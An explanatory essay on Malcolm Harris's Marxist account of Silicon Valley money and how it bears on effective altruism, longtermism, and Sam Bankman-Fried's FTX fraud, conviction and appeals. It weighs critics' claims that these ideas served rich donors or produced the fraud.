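# Malcolm Harris on effective altruism, longtermism and Sam Bankman-Fried

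## Who is Malcolm Harris, and what happened at FTX?

Malcolm Harris, born in 1988, is an American journalist and critic who writes about capitalism as a Marxist. His family moved to Palo Alto, California, while he was in grade school, and he grew up there, next door to Stanford University. He took part in Occupy Wall Street, edits the online magazine *The New Inquiry*, and has written several books. *Kids These Days* (2017) argues that American society raises its young as "human capital": parents and schools build up a stock of skills, and employers collect most of the gains. An essay collection, *Shit Is Fucked Up and Bullshit*, followed in 2020, and *What's Left* (2025) weighs markets, collective action and communism as responses to the climate crisis. (Sam Harris, the podcaster who interviewed some of the people in this story, is someone else.)

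*Palo Alto: A History of California, Capitalism, and the World*, published in February 2023, is Harris's most relevant book here. He describes it as a Marxist history, which in practice means he explains Silicon Valley by who owned the land and the companies, who did the work, and where the owners invested their profits next, and much less by the genius of individual founders. His model for this history is the "Palo Alto System," the railroad baron Leland Stanford's method of racing very young horses to show their promise early.

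The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed three months before the book appeared. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, grew up at Stanford and was a leading donor to the effective altruism movement. Harris has said little about that movement by name, so most of his view of it has to be inferred from his broader account of Silicon Valley and its money. To judge that account, it helps to know what the movement's members believed and what Bankman-Fried did.

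### Effective altruism, earning to give and longtermism

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of doing the most good with a given amount of money or time. For example, $5,000 might cover a tenth of the cost of training one guide dog for a blind person. The same money spent on insecticide-treated bed nets in a malarial region might save a child's life, according to rough estimates by the charity evaluator GiveWell. An effective altruist would buy the nets, and would switch to something else if the estimates changed.

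The movement took shape at Oxford. In 2009 two philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers (the name is roughly the number of hours in a working life). Later that year the people around these two groups chose the name Centre for Effective Altruism for an umbrella organization. Their forerunners included the philosopher Peter Singer and GiveWell, which two former hedge fund analysts had started in 2007.

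Earning to give means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. Suppose a graduate can work for a charity at $50,000 a year or for a trading firm at $300,000. If she takes the trading job and gives away half her salary, her $150,000 pays for three charity workers. The argument also depends on who would otherwise have filled each job. At the charity, she would displace another applicant who was probably nearly as good, so she would add little. The trading firm would hire someone else if she turned it down, and that person would most likely keep the money. By this reasoning, the real difference she makes is her donations, and any harm the job does would have happened anyway. The claim about harm is much weaker than the claim about donations, because it assumes that the person in the job doesn't change what the firm does.

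Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. The usual example is human extinction. If humanity lasts another million years at about today's population, with lives of about a century, some 80 trillion people have yet to be born. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save 80 million lives in expectation, which is to say on average across all the ways things could go:

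80,000,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 80,000,000

Nobody can buy bed nets cheaply enough to compete with that. So a longtermist who trusts the multiplication might fund research on preventing engineered pandemics or disasters from advanced AI, even if the project will very probably make no difference. Effective altruists need not accept this reasoning, and many still give mainly to global health or animal welfare. But by 2022, Bankman-Fried's largest charitable plans had come to serve longtermism.

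### From Stanford to FTX

Bankman-Fried was born in 1992 and grew up on the Stanford campus, where his parents, Joseph Bankman and Barbara Fried, taught law. He studied physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2012 MacAskill was in town looking for recruits and met him for lunch. Bankman-Fried cared about animal welfare and was thinking of working on it directly, but MacAskill argued for earning to give instead. Bankman-Fried took the advice. He went to work at Jane Street, a New York trading firm, and gave away around half of his pay.

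He left in 2017 and founded Alameda Research, a trading firm that began with arbitrage, which is buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is dear. Bitcoin at the time sold for noticeably more in Japan than in the United States, and Alameda's early business was to buy in one place and sell in the other. In 2019 he founded FTX, an exchange on which customers could trade cryptocurrencies and borrow to make larger bets. By 2022 they were trading $10 billion to $15 billion a day, according to the appeals judge Barrington Parker (2026), in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, the fullest recent court account of the case. (Parker draws the facts from the trial evidence in the light most favorable to the prosecution, as courts do after a conviction. But he also notes that Bankman-Fried doesn't meaningfully contest most of that evidence.)

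FTX's trouble came from its ties to Alameda, which Bankman-Fried also controlled. Alameda was FTX's largest customer and its main market maker, meaning it was always ready to buy and sell so that other customers had someone to trade with. In return, it received a large line of credit and permission to run a negative balance on the exchange. Some version of this arrangement would have been defensible, but not the one Gary Wang described at trial. Wang, who co-founded FTX and had known Bankman-Fried since childhood, testified that the two of them had written "special privileges" into FTX's code that let Alameda withdraw without limit, backed by a $65 billion credit line. Some customers who thought they were sending money to FTX were sending it to Alameda's bank account. Meanwhile, Bankman-Fried was telling the public that FTX kept customer funds safe and did not invest them.

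So Alameda could spend FTX customers' deposits, and nobody outside would notice as long as crypto prices rose and few customers withdrew money at the same time. Prices fell in 2022. Parker puts Alameda's assets minus its debts at more than $40 billion in late 2021 and around $10 billion in June 2022. Lenders began to recall their loans. Caroline Ellison, who by then ran Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried directed her to repay the lenders with customers' money and to send one of them a false balance sheet that made the firm look richer.

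On November 2, 2022, a crypto news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. Customers rushed to withdraw their money. Much of Alameda's wealth consisted of tokens tied to FTX itself, so the panic also reduced the value of the assets that might have covered the withdrawals. Bankman-Fried posted on Twitter that "FTX is fine. Assets are fine," then deleted the post. On November 11, he resigned as chief executive and FTX filed for bankruptcy. Alameda owed the exchange about $8 billion.

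According to Parker, the missing money went to unrelated investments, Alameda's losses, political contributions, real estate and a lavish way of life. Parker doesn't list gifts to charity, but this is only weak evidence that customers' money didn't fund any, because it had passed through the same accounts as Alameda's own money.

### The conviction, the appeal and the pardon request

Prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried in December 2022. In November 2023, after a four-week trial in New York, a jury convicted him on all seven counts: two of wire fraud, two of wire fraud conspiracy, and one each of conspiracy to commit securities fraud, commodities fraud and money laundering. The most damaging witnesses came from his inner circle. Ellison told the jury that working under him had made her "more willing to do things like lie and steal." Nishad Singh, the head of engineering, said he had wanted to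 resign once he understood the scale of what he had joined.

In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. Larry Neumeister of the Associated Press reported in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026) that Kaplan had counted losses of about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders.

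Bankman-Fried's defense has been much the same ever since. He says that FTX was short of cash but always had enough assets, that he believed he could repay everyone, and that later events proved him right. FTX's stake in Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, gives him some support. It rose so much in value after the collapse that it "substantially helped to fund restitution" to customers, the crypto critic Molly White writes in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal*. Customers did get dollars back, but the bankruptcy estate valued their coins at the depressed prices of November 2022, so anyone who had held bitcoin missed the recovery in its price.

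None of this helps him legally. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that using a material lie to get someone's money is fraud, whether or not the liar means the victim to end up poorer. Parker and two colleagues applied that rule on June 12, 2026, and upheld both the conviction and the forfeiture. They reasoned that FTX's customers became victims of fraud as soon as Bankman-Fried moved their money to Alameda, however sure he was that he could return it. The ruling also seems ethically right. Depositors who agreed to hold bitcoin on an exchange did not agree to put money into someone else's venture bets, and a lucky result doesn't mean they consented.

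He also wrote his own motion for a new trial, and had to assure the court that his parents had only suggested improvements to it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bankman-Fried Says Parents Made Suggestions, Didn’t Write Motion* (2026). He then asked to withdraw the motion, saying Kaplan would not decide it fairly. Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026) reports that Kaplan refused to let him withdraw the motion and denied it on April 28, 2026.

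By early June he had also applied to President Trump for a pardon (*The Straits Times*, *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon*, 2026). White noticed that he had, oddly, asked for a "pardon after completion of sentence," which would restore rights such as voting but would not get him out any sooner. She also thinks his chances are poor, because Trump has sounded reluctant, the crypto industry does not want him back, and he no longer has money to win allies. On June 17 two senators, the Republican Cynthia Lummis and the Democrat Ruben Gallego, introduced a resolution against any clemency (Camila Grigera Naón, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s pardon faces bipartisan pushback in Congress*, *Fortune*, 2026).

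Bankman-Fried's remaining option is the Supreme Court, where he filed a petition on September 10, 2026. He asks the justices to decide whether prosecutors in a case like his may present evidence of what the victims lost, and whether the Constitution's ban on excessive fines allows a forfeiture so large that he might be unable to support himself after prison. As of late October the petition was pending, with the government's answer due on November 16, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). The Court takes very few of the cases brought to it.

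### How much he had, promised and gave

At its peak, Bankman-Fried's fortune was about $26 billion on paper. Most of it was his share of FTX, valued at the price investors had paid for small slices of the company, together with tokens that FTX had created itself. He could never have sold it all for anything close to that, and in November 2022 its value fell to roughly nothing within days.

Bankman-Fried gave to longtermist causes mainly through the FTX Future Fund, which opened in early 2022 and whose interests included pandemics and the safe development of AI. According to the news site CryptoGlobe (2022), he supplied most of the money, and his colleagues Ellison, Wang and Singh made major contributions. All three later testified against him at his fraud trial.

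In its launch notice, *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), the FTX Future Fund said it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year. Its staff thought they could "in principle" deploy $1 billion, but only if they found enough good projects. CryptoGlobe led with the $1 billion figure and also reported Bankman-Fried's hope of donating over a billion dollars in the next few years and more after that.

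The FTX Future Fund's staff wanted to move fast. *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* describes how they invited 21 part-time grantmakers from outside the fund and offered them budgets, typically from $250,000 to a few million dollars each, to spend at their own discretion within about six months. The program was meant to find opportunities that well-placed individuals can see but a large funder misses. It also meant that one person could decide how to spend a good deal of money.

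By September 2022 the fund had announced grants and investments of around $160 million. That was well above the promised minimum, but only about a sixth of the billion and 0.6 percent of Bankman-Fried's peak fortune. Customers' losses were about fifty times as large. The $160 million also counts commitments, and some of those grants were never paid. On November 10, the day before the bankruptcy, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honor many of them. Recipients therefore received less than $160 million. The exact amount is hard to determine, especially because FTX's bankruptcy estate later tried to recover some of the money the fund had already paid.

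## What has Harris said about Bankman-Fried and Silicon Valley's money?

Harris has said very little in public about Bankman-Fried. The most direct item is a February 2023 podcast in which he discussed his new book with the broadcaster Andrew Keen. Literary Hub's *Malcolm Harris on the Larger Than Life Characters of Silicon Valley* lists their topics as Leland Stanford, eugenics, Herbert Hoover's technocracy, the black sweaters of Elizabeth Holmes (founder of the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos) and "Sam Bankman-Fried's parents," who are both Stanford law professors. The show's own site, Keen On America, has the same list. The list doesn't show which man brought up the parents or what Harris thinks of them.

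Harris was blunter about crypto, and earlier. On October 28, 2022, five days before the story about Alameda's balance sheet that set off the run on FTX, *New York* magazine published his essay on "technofeudalism," the idea that tech companies now rule the rest of us like landlords. Harris wrote that if the "cryptocurrency sovereigns" and the people selling virtual real estate were right about themselves, cyber barons might well rule us, "so it's a good thing that they're totally full of shit." (The host reads the line back to him in For The Wild's *Malcolm Harris on the Globalization of Forgetfulness*.) He was mocking the power that crypto's promoters claimed to have, not predicting that FTX would fail. The University of Maryland's *How Digital Power Structures Are Reshaping Society* summarizes him as arguing that Big Tech really has created a new feudal system, but he told For The Wild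 that he had conceded only that it can seem that way, and had spent most of the essay arguing against the idea.

After the collapse, Harris went further. In an interview with Maris Kreizman for Literary Hub, *Malcolm Harris on Palo Alto, the “Town That Efficiency Built”*, he called crypto "just straight up a pyramid scheme" and said "venerable venture capital firms" had gone all in on it. He added that anyone who thought critically could see this the whole time. That was easy to say in early 2023, but his October essay shows that he was already a skeptic before the collapse. He didn't name FTX in that interview or in a May 2023 one, *Slowing Our Roll on Silicon Valley*, although Tumin (2023) mentioned the FTX court case when introducing it. In the May interview he used "pyramid scheme" again, but about Leland Stanford's railroad. He said Stanford's partners made Stanford the public face of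 the company so that he would take the blame.

Harris's author page at *The Nation* lists two related articles from before FTX fell: "Silicon Valley Founders Are Not the Protagonists of Reality" (March 2022), on why nobody should treat the fall of bloated start-ups as tragedy, and "We're in the Midst of a White-Collar Crime Wave" (April 2022), on how rarely financial crime leads to serious punishment. He appears to have published no sustained piece on effective altruism or longtermism, so readers have to infer most of his view of Bankman-Fried from his account of Silicon Valley.

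### From horses to start-ups

Leland Stanford bred trotting horses, and the profit was in selling their semen. But a stallion took years to prove himself. Trainers usually waited until a horse was about two years old before testing its speed. To find out whether that speed was inherited, a breeder then had to wait for the offspring to grow up too, and feed all the horses in the meantime.

Stanford and his head trainer, Charles Marvin, decided to find out sooner. They borrowed the idea of the kindergarten from Germany, built a shrunken track, and ran colts on it as fast and as young as they could. Other trainers avoided this because young horses break their legs and tear their ligaments. Stanford could afford the injuries, and he learned early which colts deserved more of his money. In WNYC Studios' *Silicon Valley’s History of Fumbles with Capitalism*, Harris describes the result as the fastest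 young horses in the world. He also says Stanford's business plan was to make each of America's roughly 13 million horses worth $100 more, which would add $1.3 billion to the country's wealth.

He never came close. Harris explained to Kreizman that Stanford sold genes by claiming that a champion's speed had been in them all along, but much of the speed came from an expensive training center that the buyer couldn't take home. Racing colts early therefore gave Stanford "an optimized sense of potential," which was excellent for sales but a poor guide to how the buyer's own foals would do.

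Harris thinks start-up finance works the same way. Founders optimize for "the presentation of potential," he told Hager in *The Obscene Invention of California Capitalism*. His example is Instagram, which sold for a great deal of money before it was much of a company. A buyer or investor pays for growth that hasn't happened yet, and the money may then help to make it happen. This system wastes businesses that are useful, and even profitable, at a modest size. They can't get this kind of funding because they can't show that they will become enormous.

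Harris told Tumin that investors have become rich by selling their shares at the right time in companies that never made money, and he named Uber and Stripe as examples. Those examples are weaker now, because Uber reported an operating profit for 2023 and Stripe says it was profitable in 2024. A patient investor could reply that the years of losses were needed to build the companies. Harris is still right that early investors can make a fortune by selling before anyone knows whether the business works.

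Bankman-Fried resembles a very fast colt, a comparison Harris doesn't make in these interviews but which follows naturally from what he says. Bankman-Fried grew up on the land where Stanford had kept his horses, founded Alameda at 25 and FTX at 27, and was worth $26 billion on paper by about 30. One difference is that Stanford bore the loss himself when a colt went lame, while much of the loss from FTX's failure fell on customers who had never agreed to bet on its founder.

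### Money that needs somewhere to go

Why would anyone pay so much for potential? Harris thinks the owners of capital have more of it than they can place. "The world has too much money," he told WNYC, and Silicon Valley's job is to absorb it by offering high returns "based on some really exciting story about the future." This is an old Marxist idea. When Chen, in *Malcolm Harris on Palo Alto, Political Awakenings, and Being Replaced by Robots*, asked him to recommend one book from his research, Harris suggested Paul Baran's *The Political Economy of Growth*, a classic study of what capitalist economies do with their surplus. (Baran, as it happens, taught at Stanford.)

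Harris thinks California's bankers once had an easier job, because farmland, water rights, the movie business and the Disney company were worth lending to. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, he told WNYC that it had "too many deposits and not enough places to put it." He's about half right. The bank did take in start-ups' cash faster than it could lend it out, so it bought long-term bonds. But it failed because interest rates rose, the bonds lost value, and the depositors panicked. A bank with the same glut of deposits and safer bonds would probably have survived.

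Harris best illustrates surplus capital with the example of an investor who has to invest $100 million. A good bookstore is no use to her because it would use up only a small fraction of the money. A plan to revolutionize reading for the entire world, which Harris calls "BookFlix", might be the worst idea anyone has ever had, but it can take the whole $100 million. If it's one of 20 bets, Harris says, it only has to show a 1-in-15 chance of doing great.

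Harris doesn't do the sums, but they are worth doing. Twenty bets of $100 million come to $2 billion. If each has a 1-in-15 chance and they succeed or fail independently, then the chance that at least one succeeds is about 75 percent:

1 − (14/15)^20 ≈ 0.75

For the fund to break even on average, each winner has to return 15 times its stake, or $1.5 billion. One such winner would still leave the fund $500 million short. The fund needs two to come out ahead, and it gets two or more only about 39 percent of the time. If a winner instead returns 20 times its stake, one is enough to recover all the money invested, and the fund earns a third on its money on average. Harris probably has this case in mind when he mentions one in 20 alongside one in 15.

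So the bet makes sense for the investor if the odds are real. Harris says the founder has to *show* a 1-in-15 chance, and a good story can do that. If the true chance is 1 in 40 and winners return 20 times their stake, the fund loses half its money on average. Finding out would take years, and the result would be weak evidence, because a fund with true 1-in-15 odds still loses all 20 bets about a quarter of the time. Fund managers also have a reason not to give the money back, since they typically collect a yearly fee of around 2 percent of what they manage, which on $2 billion is $40 million.

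The judge who sentenced Bankman-Fried put FTX investors' losses at $1.7 billion, equal to 17 of the $100 million bets Harris describes. According to Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz dodged the FTX bullet* (2022), the collapse embarrassed several famous venture firms. Andreessen Horowitz, the biggest crypto investor, escaped only because it had already backed FTX's competitor Coinbase and so couldn't invest in FTX. Its crypto fund had still lost 40 percent of its value in the first half of 2022. This is decent evidence for Harris's view that investors funded the whole category without much discrimination. It also fits the arithmetic, since a fund that expects most of its bets to become worthless can absorb another loss and has less reason to examine any one company's books closely.

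The theory explains the investors' $1.7 billion much better than it explains the customers' $8 billion. Most customers had deposits on an exchange, and Bankman-Fried took them; they weren't looking for somewhere to invest surplus capital. Nor was FTX quite a pyramid scheme, in which early participants get their gains from people who join later. That describes many crypto tokens, but FTX collected real trading fees and could have kept doing so if Alameda had left the deposits alone. Surplus capital made FTX big and may have made its backers careless, but it doesn't explain the code that let Alameda withdraw without limit.

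### Hippies and missiles

Harris also thinks that what founders believe usually matters less than what they build. He explained this to The New Republic using the example of the hippies. In the popular history of Silicon Valley, the 1960s counterculture brought its love of openness and freedom to the personal computer and the internet. Many critics accept that history but think it turned out badly, because the hippies' distrust of government and high regard for the individual led to the free-market politics of the 1980s. Harris had planned to write a version of the critics' story himself, but the more he worked on it, the more it looked to him like "branding."

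Harris found the Cold War instead. He thinks Palo Alto's characteristic product was the nuclear missile, because so many of the electronics and testing instruments came from there. Some of the engineers may have sincerely thought of themselves as hippies, but Harris said that if a hippie builds nuclear missiles all day, "it's the missiles that are important."

Harris doesn't apply this to Bankman-Fried, but it's easy to see how it applies. Whether Bankman-Fried really meant to give his fortune away matters less than what FTX and Alameda did and with whose money. That seems like the right priority. But giving money away is also an action. Bankman-Fried's beliefs led him to work at Jane Street instead of an animal charity, and his fund later announced around $160 million in grants. Anyone who judges him by what he did has to count the grants along with the fraud.

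Harris thinks some beliefs are more than branding. Stanford's first president, David Starr Jordan, was a eugenicist who set up a subject called bionomics, which studied organisms under controlled conditions in order to improve them. In Cleveland Review of Books' *Palo Alto, Disinterred*, Harris calls bionomics "still the faith of Palo Alto." In Mental Hellth's *Surviving Techno-Dystopia*, he says the investor Peter Thiel and Elon Musk seem to be trying to raise themselves above humanity, and he takes this to be the goal of the system that produced them. His best justification for taking eugenic ideas more seriously than hippie ones is that people at Stanford acted on the eugenics, while the hippies' ideals didn't stop any missiles. Jordan recruited the psychologist Lewis Terman, Terman turned a French test into the Stanford–Binet IQ test, and the army used IQ tests to sort recruits in the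 First World War. Whether people act on their ideas is a reasonable test of those ideas' importance, and effective altruists could ask Harris to apply it to them.

Harris is less flexible about whether individuals matter. He told the Cleveland Review of Books that history is "a question of forces, not men," and told For The Wild that if any particular person hadn't come along, someone else would have filled the same role. By this reasoning, another founder would have taken the venture money if Bankman-Fried hadn't. That's very plausible, but it's much less plausible that the other founder would also have stolen the deposits.

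William Shockley, one of the book's main characters, raises a similar problem. He shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, brought silicon to the valley, and became notorious for his racism. Harris presents him as a product of Stanford, where his mother had studied mining engineering and psychologists had tested him as a child. But in 1957 eight of his employees quit together and started Fairchild Semiconductor, and two of them later founded Intel. The industry took off when his best people left because they couldn't bear to work for him, which is awkward for Harris's account if Shockley stands for the spirit of Silicon Valley.

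Harris's method gives him a partial answer. The eight left because Shockley was a terrible manager, years before he began campaigning about race and intelligence, so their leaving doesn't show that they rejected his ideas. They went on making silicon components with money from a New York company, and the military was an important early customer, so the forces Harris cares about continued without Shockley. But the eight also changed who owned the industry and set an example for later engineers who quit one company to start the next. They might have stayed under a more tolerable boss, and it's far from obvious that eight other people would have done what they did.

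## Are effective altruism and longtermism an ideology of the Silicon Valley elite?

Many critics think effective altruism and longtermism are an ideology of the Silicon Valley elite. Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), an interview with the historian Émile P. Torres, calls them "Silicon Valley's favorite ideas for changing the world for the better." In *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, Kessler (2024) argues that the leaders of big technology companies now draw much of their ideology from longtermism.

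The charge conflates three claims: that the ideas came from Silicon Valley, that they serve its rich donors, and that they led Bankman-Fried to commit fraud. Each could be true without the others. For example, an idea from Oxford could serve a billionaire in California, and he could believe it without committing fraud.

### Oxford and Berkeley

Effective altruism began in Oxford, not in Silicon Valley. Even Alice Crary, a fierce critic of the movement, traces it there in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023). The argument behind it dates to 1972, when the Australian philosopher Peter Singer asked why people feel bound to save a child drowning in front of them but not one dying in Bangladesh.

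Longtermism also came mostly from Oxford. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) started the modern debate about what we owe to people who don't exist yet. In 2002 Nick Bostrom, who soon after founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, introduced the term "existential risk" for anything that might wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or destroy most of its potential.

California's main contribution was the worry about AI. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* traces the movement to three sources: philosophy from Singer and Bostrom, early research on AI at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and newly rich Silicon Valley donors who wanted to give money away by the methods that had made it. Peter Thiel was an early funder of MIRI. Even on AI, it's hard to say who influenced whom, because Bostrom and MIRI's founder,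 Eliezer Yudkowsky, both belonged in the 1990s to a mailing list for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology.

Kessler shows that some tech leaders like these ideas, but he interprets support for them very broadly. His best example is Elon Musk, who called MacAskill's book on longtermism "a close match" for his own philosophy. He also includes Jeff Bezos, who wants a trillion people living in space, but Bezos took that vision from the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill. He cites a 2015 letter in which Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan wrote that future lives matter as much as present ones, but plenty of people who have never heard of longtermism believe that too. Members of the elite also disagree about these ideas. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed "existential risk" among the ideas of the enemy in a 2023 manifesto.

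So the claim about origin is false for effective altruism and mostly false for longtermism, with a real exception for AI.

### What rich donors get

Crary's more serious complaint is about the function effective altruism serves. Effective altruists try to judge from "the point of view of the universe," so that a unit of wellbeing counts the same wherever and whenever it occurs. This works well enough for bed nets, but Crary thinks it can't work for racism or the dispossession of Indigenous people, because understanding those wrongs requires knowing how one group came to dominate another and why it still does. Effective altruists therefore pay for remedies and leave alone the institutions that made people poor. This suits rich donors, and their money lets private organizations shape public life with little accountability, helped by tax exemptions that cost the public money.

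Crary argues that longtermism makes the arrangement even more comfortable. Present misery looks small beside trillions of future lives, and the donors can see themselves as saviors of the world instead of asking how they got rich. Her main example is climate change. MacAskill and his colleague Toby Ord discuss clean energy, geoengineering and international agreements, none of which would much disturb the economic system. MacAskill also writes that companies like Shell need to go out of business, but Crary calls this "empty rhetoric" because he recommends donating to effective charities as the way to achieve it.

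She overstates what the method rules out. Effective altruists can draw on history, as MacAskill does when he discusses the abolition of slavery at length. But she has a point about practice. In 2018 MacAskill said that before recommending a structural shift in power, he would need an argument that opposing inequality in some particular way was the best thing to do. In practice, this seemingly neutral standard favors whatever is easy to measure over revolutions, which have not been tested in randomized trials.

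Crary also traces grants from the FTX Future Fund. It committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and which MacAskill advises, and about $7 million to fellowships, prizes and the like at these and other organizations connected to MacAskill. The total of $36 million was more than a fifth of everything the fund had announced. These figures are better evidence of what the movement got from Bankman-Fried than of what he got from it, which was mainly a reputation. In September 2022 Sequoia, a venture firm that had invested in FTX, published a profile titled "Sam Bankman-Fried has a Savior Complex – and Maybe You Should Too."

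One reply is that much of the movement's money went to the poor. MIT Technology Review reports that GiveWell directed over $187 million to malaria nets and medication in 2021 alone, which by GiveWell's estimate saved more than 36,000 lives. That is more money than the FTX Future Fund ever announced for anything. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had given $260 million to reduce risks from AI by 2022, but that total covers every year since it began.

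Wenar (2024) disputes GiveWell's estimates in *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*. He suggests asking effective altruists "how many people they've killed," because aid can do harm that a count of lives saved leaves out. But the harms would have to be enormous to make distributing bed nets a scheme for the benefit of donors, since the main beneficiaries are the people who sleep under the nets.

This answers anyone who thinks the movement exists only to serve the rich. It doesn't quite answer Crary, who could accept every claim about lives saved and still say that the movement never threatened the donors' position. A billionaire who wants to look deserving will do better funding malaria nets than AI research. But by that standard, supporting almost any charity, including an art museum, would count as a rich man's ideology. Effective altruists at least expect him to give away most of his fortune,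 which would be an odd requirement for a self-serving doctrine. Bankman-Fried got around that requirement by promising to give later. He told MacAskill many times that he would give away 99 percent of his fortune, and MacAskill repeated this on podcasts, so Bankman-Fried got credit for the promise years before he would have to keep it.

Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who is a longtermist by some definitions, makes a version of the charge that doesn't assume bad faith. He told MIT Technology Review that a few key funders "either consciously or unconsciously select for the ideas" they like, and that researchers learn to speak the funders' language if they want to advance. On this account, Oxford philosophers produced many ideas, and tech donors decided which ones got institutes. Nick Beckstead, who ran the FTX Future Fund, is an awkward example. He argued in his 2013 thesis that saving a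 life in a rich country might matter substantially more for the far future than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries innovate more. He later added that he didn't think lives in rich countries were intrinsically more valuable, and that public health should generally put worse-off countries first.

Kemp's account fits longtermism much better than it fits effective altruism as a whole. Singer, who inspired the movement, doubts that we live at a uniquely important moment and argues that helping people out of poverty is as good a bet for the future as almost anything else. Táíwò and Stein were about right to warn in *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?* that the movement could become "a lab and playground for wealthy donors" if it didn't change course.

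### Did the ideas produce the fraud?

David Z. Morris, who worked at CoinDesk when it published Alameda's balance sheet, argues in his book *Stealing the Future* (2025) that effective altruism taught Bankman-Fried that the ends justify the means, and that this belief drove the fraud more than greed or negligence did.

Morris explains the mechanism in a draft chapter, *“Earn to Give” and the Ethics of Mediocrity*. A second million dollars does less for a person than the first, so someone who earns for himself has a reason to stop gambling once he is comfortable. A donor has much less reason to stop, because the world's problems can absorb any amount of money. "More is always better," Bankman-Fried said on FTX's podcast in 2020. Morris thinks this reasoning led easily to betting with borrowed money, and then to using customers' money. He cites the trial testimony of Peter Easton, an accounting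 professor, that customers' deposits consistently paid for part or all of FTX's gifts. This testimony is much better evidence about whether customers' money funded the gifts than the fact that the appeal court didn't mention charity.

Bankman-Fried also took the reasoning about risk further than most people could stand. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed MacAskill for Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), recalled him saying he would bet the whole world at slightly favorable odds. Suppose a coin doubles the value of the world 51 percent of the time and destroys it otherwise. Each flip raises the expected value by 2 percent. Here is what ten flips do to the expected value and to the chance that anything is left:

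1.02^10 ≈ 1.22

0.51^10 ≈ 0.0012

So the average outcome improves by 22 percent, but the world survives only about one time in 840. Someone who would accept that bet might well ruin an exchange through recklessness, but Morris still needs to show that the philosophy led Bankman-Fried from recklessness to theft.

In *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Lies We Tell Ourselves*, a review of Morris's book for *Lawfare*, Beck (2026) argues that Bankman-Fried's beliefs may have mattered, but that Morris fails to prove they were "the dominant influence." A taste for gambling could explain as much. Elizabeth Holmes deceived Theranos's investors while believing she was improving the world, and she was not an effective altruist. Beck also wonders how firmly Bankman-Fried held any beliefs, because he later declared himself a Republican while seeking a pardon from Trump.

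Beck considers Bankman-Fried's speech at his sentencing Morris's best evidence, because Bankman-Fried defended himself when remorse might have served him better. That evidence seems weak, because defendants with no moral philosophy also insist that their companies were solvent. Ellison's testimony is stronger evidence. She told the jury that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and didn't think rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" fit into that view.

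MacAskill has contrary evidence. Years before FTX, someone shared an essay by Yudkowsky on why even people who care only about consequences should follow moral rules. Bankman-Fried commented that this was obvious and asked why anyone would bother sharing it. He may have changed his mind later, or agreed in public and reasoned differently at work.

MacAskill's account has shifted somewhat. In November 2022, he wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that he used to think harmful misuse of the movement's ideas was unlikely, and that he "was probably wrong." By 2024 he doubted that Bankman-Fried had made any utilitarian calculation. He told Clearer Thinking that he had half expected the trial to turn up a spreadsheet headed "cost-benefit analysis of fraud," but it never did. He believes Bankman-Fried was sincere about doing good, but that success made him arrogant and nobody was in a position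 to check him. MacAskill cites Eugene Soltes, a Harvard business professor who found that white-collar criminals seldom weigh costs and benefits and often don't think of their actions as fraud. He does allow for an indirect influence, in that Bankman-Fried may have felt his good deeds entitled him to a few bad ones. Psychologists call this moral licensing, though MacAskill isn't sure the experiments behind the idea hold up.

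MacAskill has an obvious interest in clearing the philosophy, and one of his arguments is poor. He says the fraud was so harmful that no utilitarian calculation could have favored it. That is true in hindsight, but an overconfident man could have miscalculated. His point about Soltes is better, since it doesn't depend on what Bankman-Fried believed.

The early history of Alameda also counts against Morris. Many of its first employees were effective altruists, and a group of them quit after telling Bankman-Fried that the company would collapse under him. They shared his beliefs but thought he was reckless, so the beliefs weren't enough to produce his behavior. Holmes's case suggests they weren't necessary for similar behavior either, though they could still have made his more likely.

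A commenter under MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* argued that effective altruists are about a millionth of humanity but committed over a tenth of the largest financial frauds ever. This comparison rests on one fraud. Bernie Madoff had been chairman of Nasdaq, so the same method would make former Nasdaq chairmen look far more dangerous than effective altruists.

Matthews (2022), in *How effective altruism let Sam Bankman-Fried happen*, blames the movement's culture rather than earning to give, billionaires' money or longtermism as such. He thinks the movement was immature, too impressed by clever philosophers, and short of the dull safeguards that older foundations have. This explains very well why so many effective altruists trusted Bankman-Fried. It explains less well why he stole, because the movement didn't run FTX, and a more professional charity would have had no say over who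 could withdraw deposits. Morris's publisher, Repeater Books, advertises a similarly modest claim, that such ideologies "helped cloak" the fraud. The Sequoia profile is good evidence for that claim.

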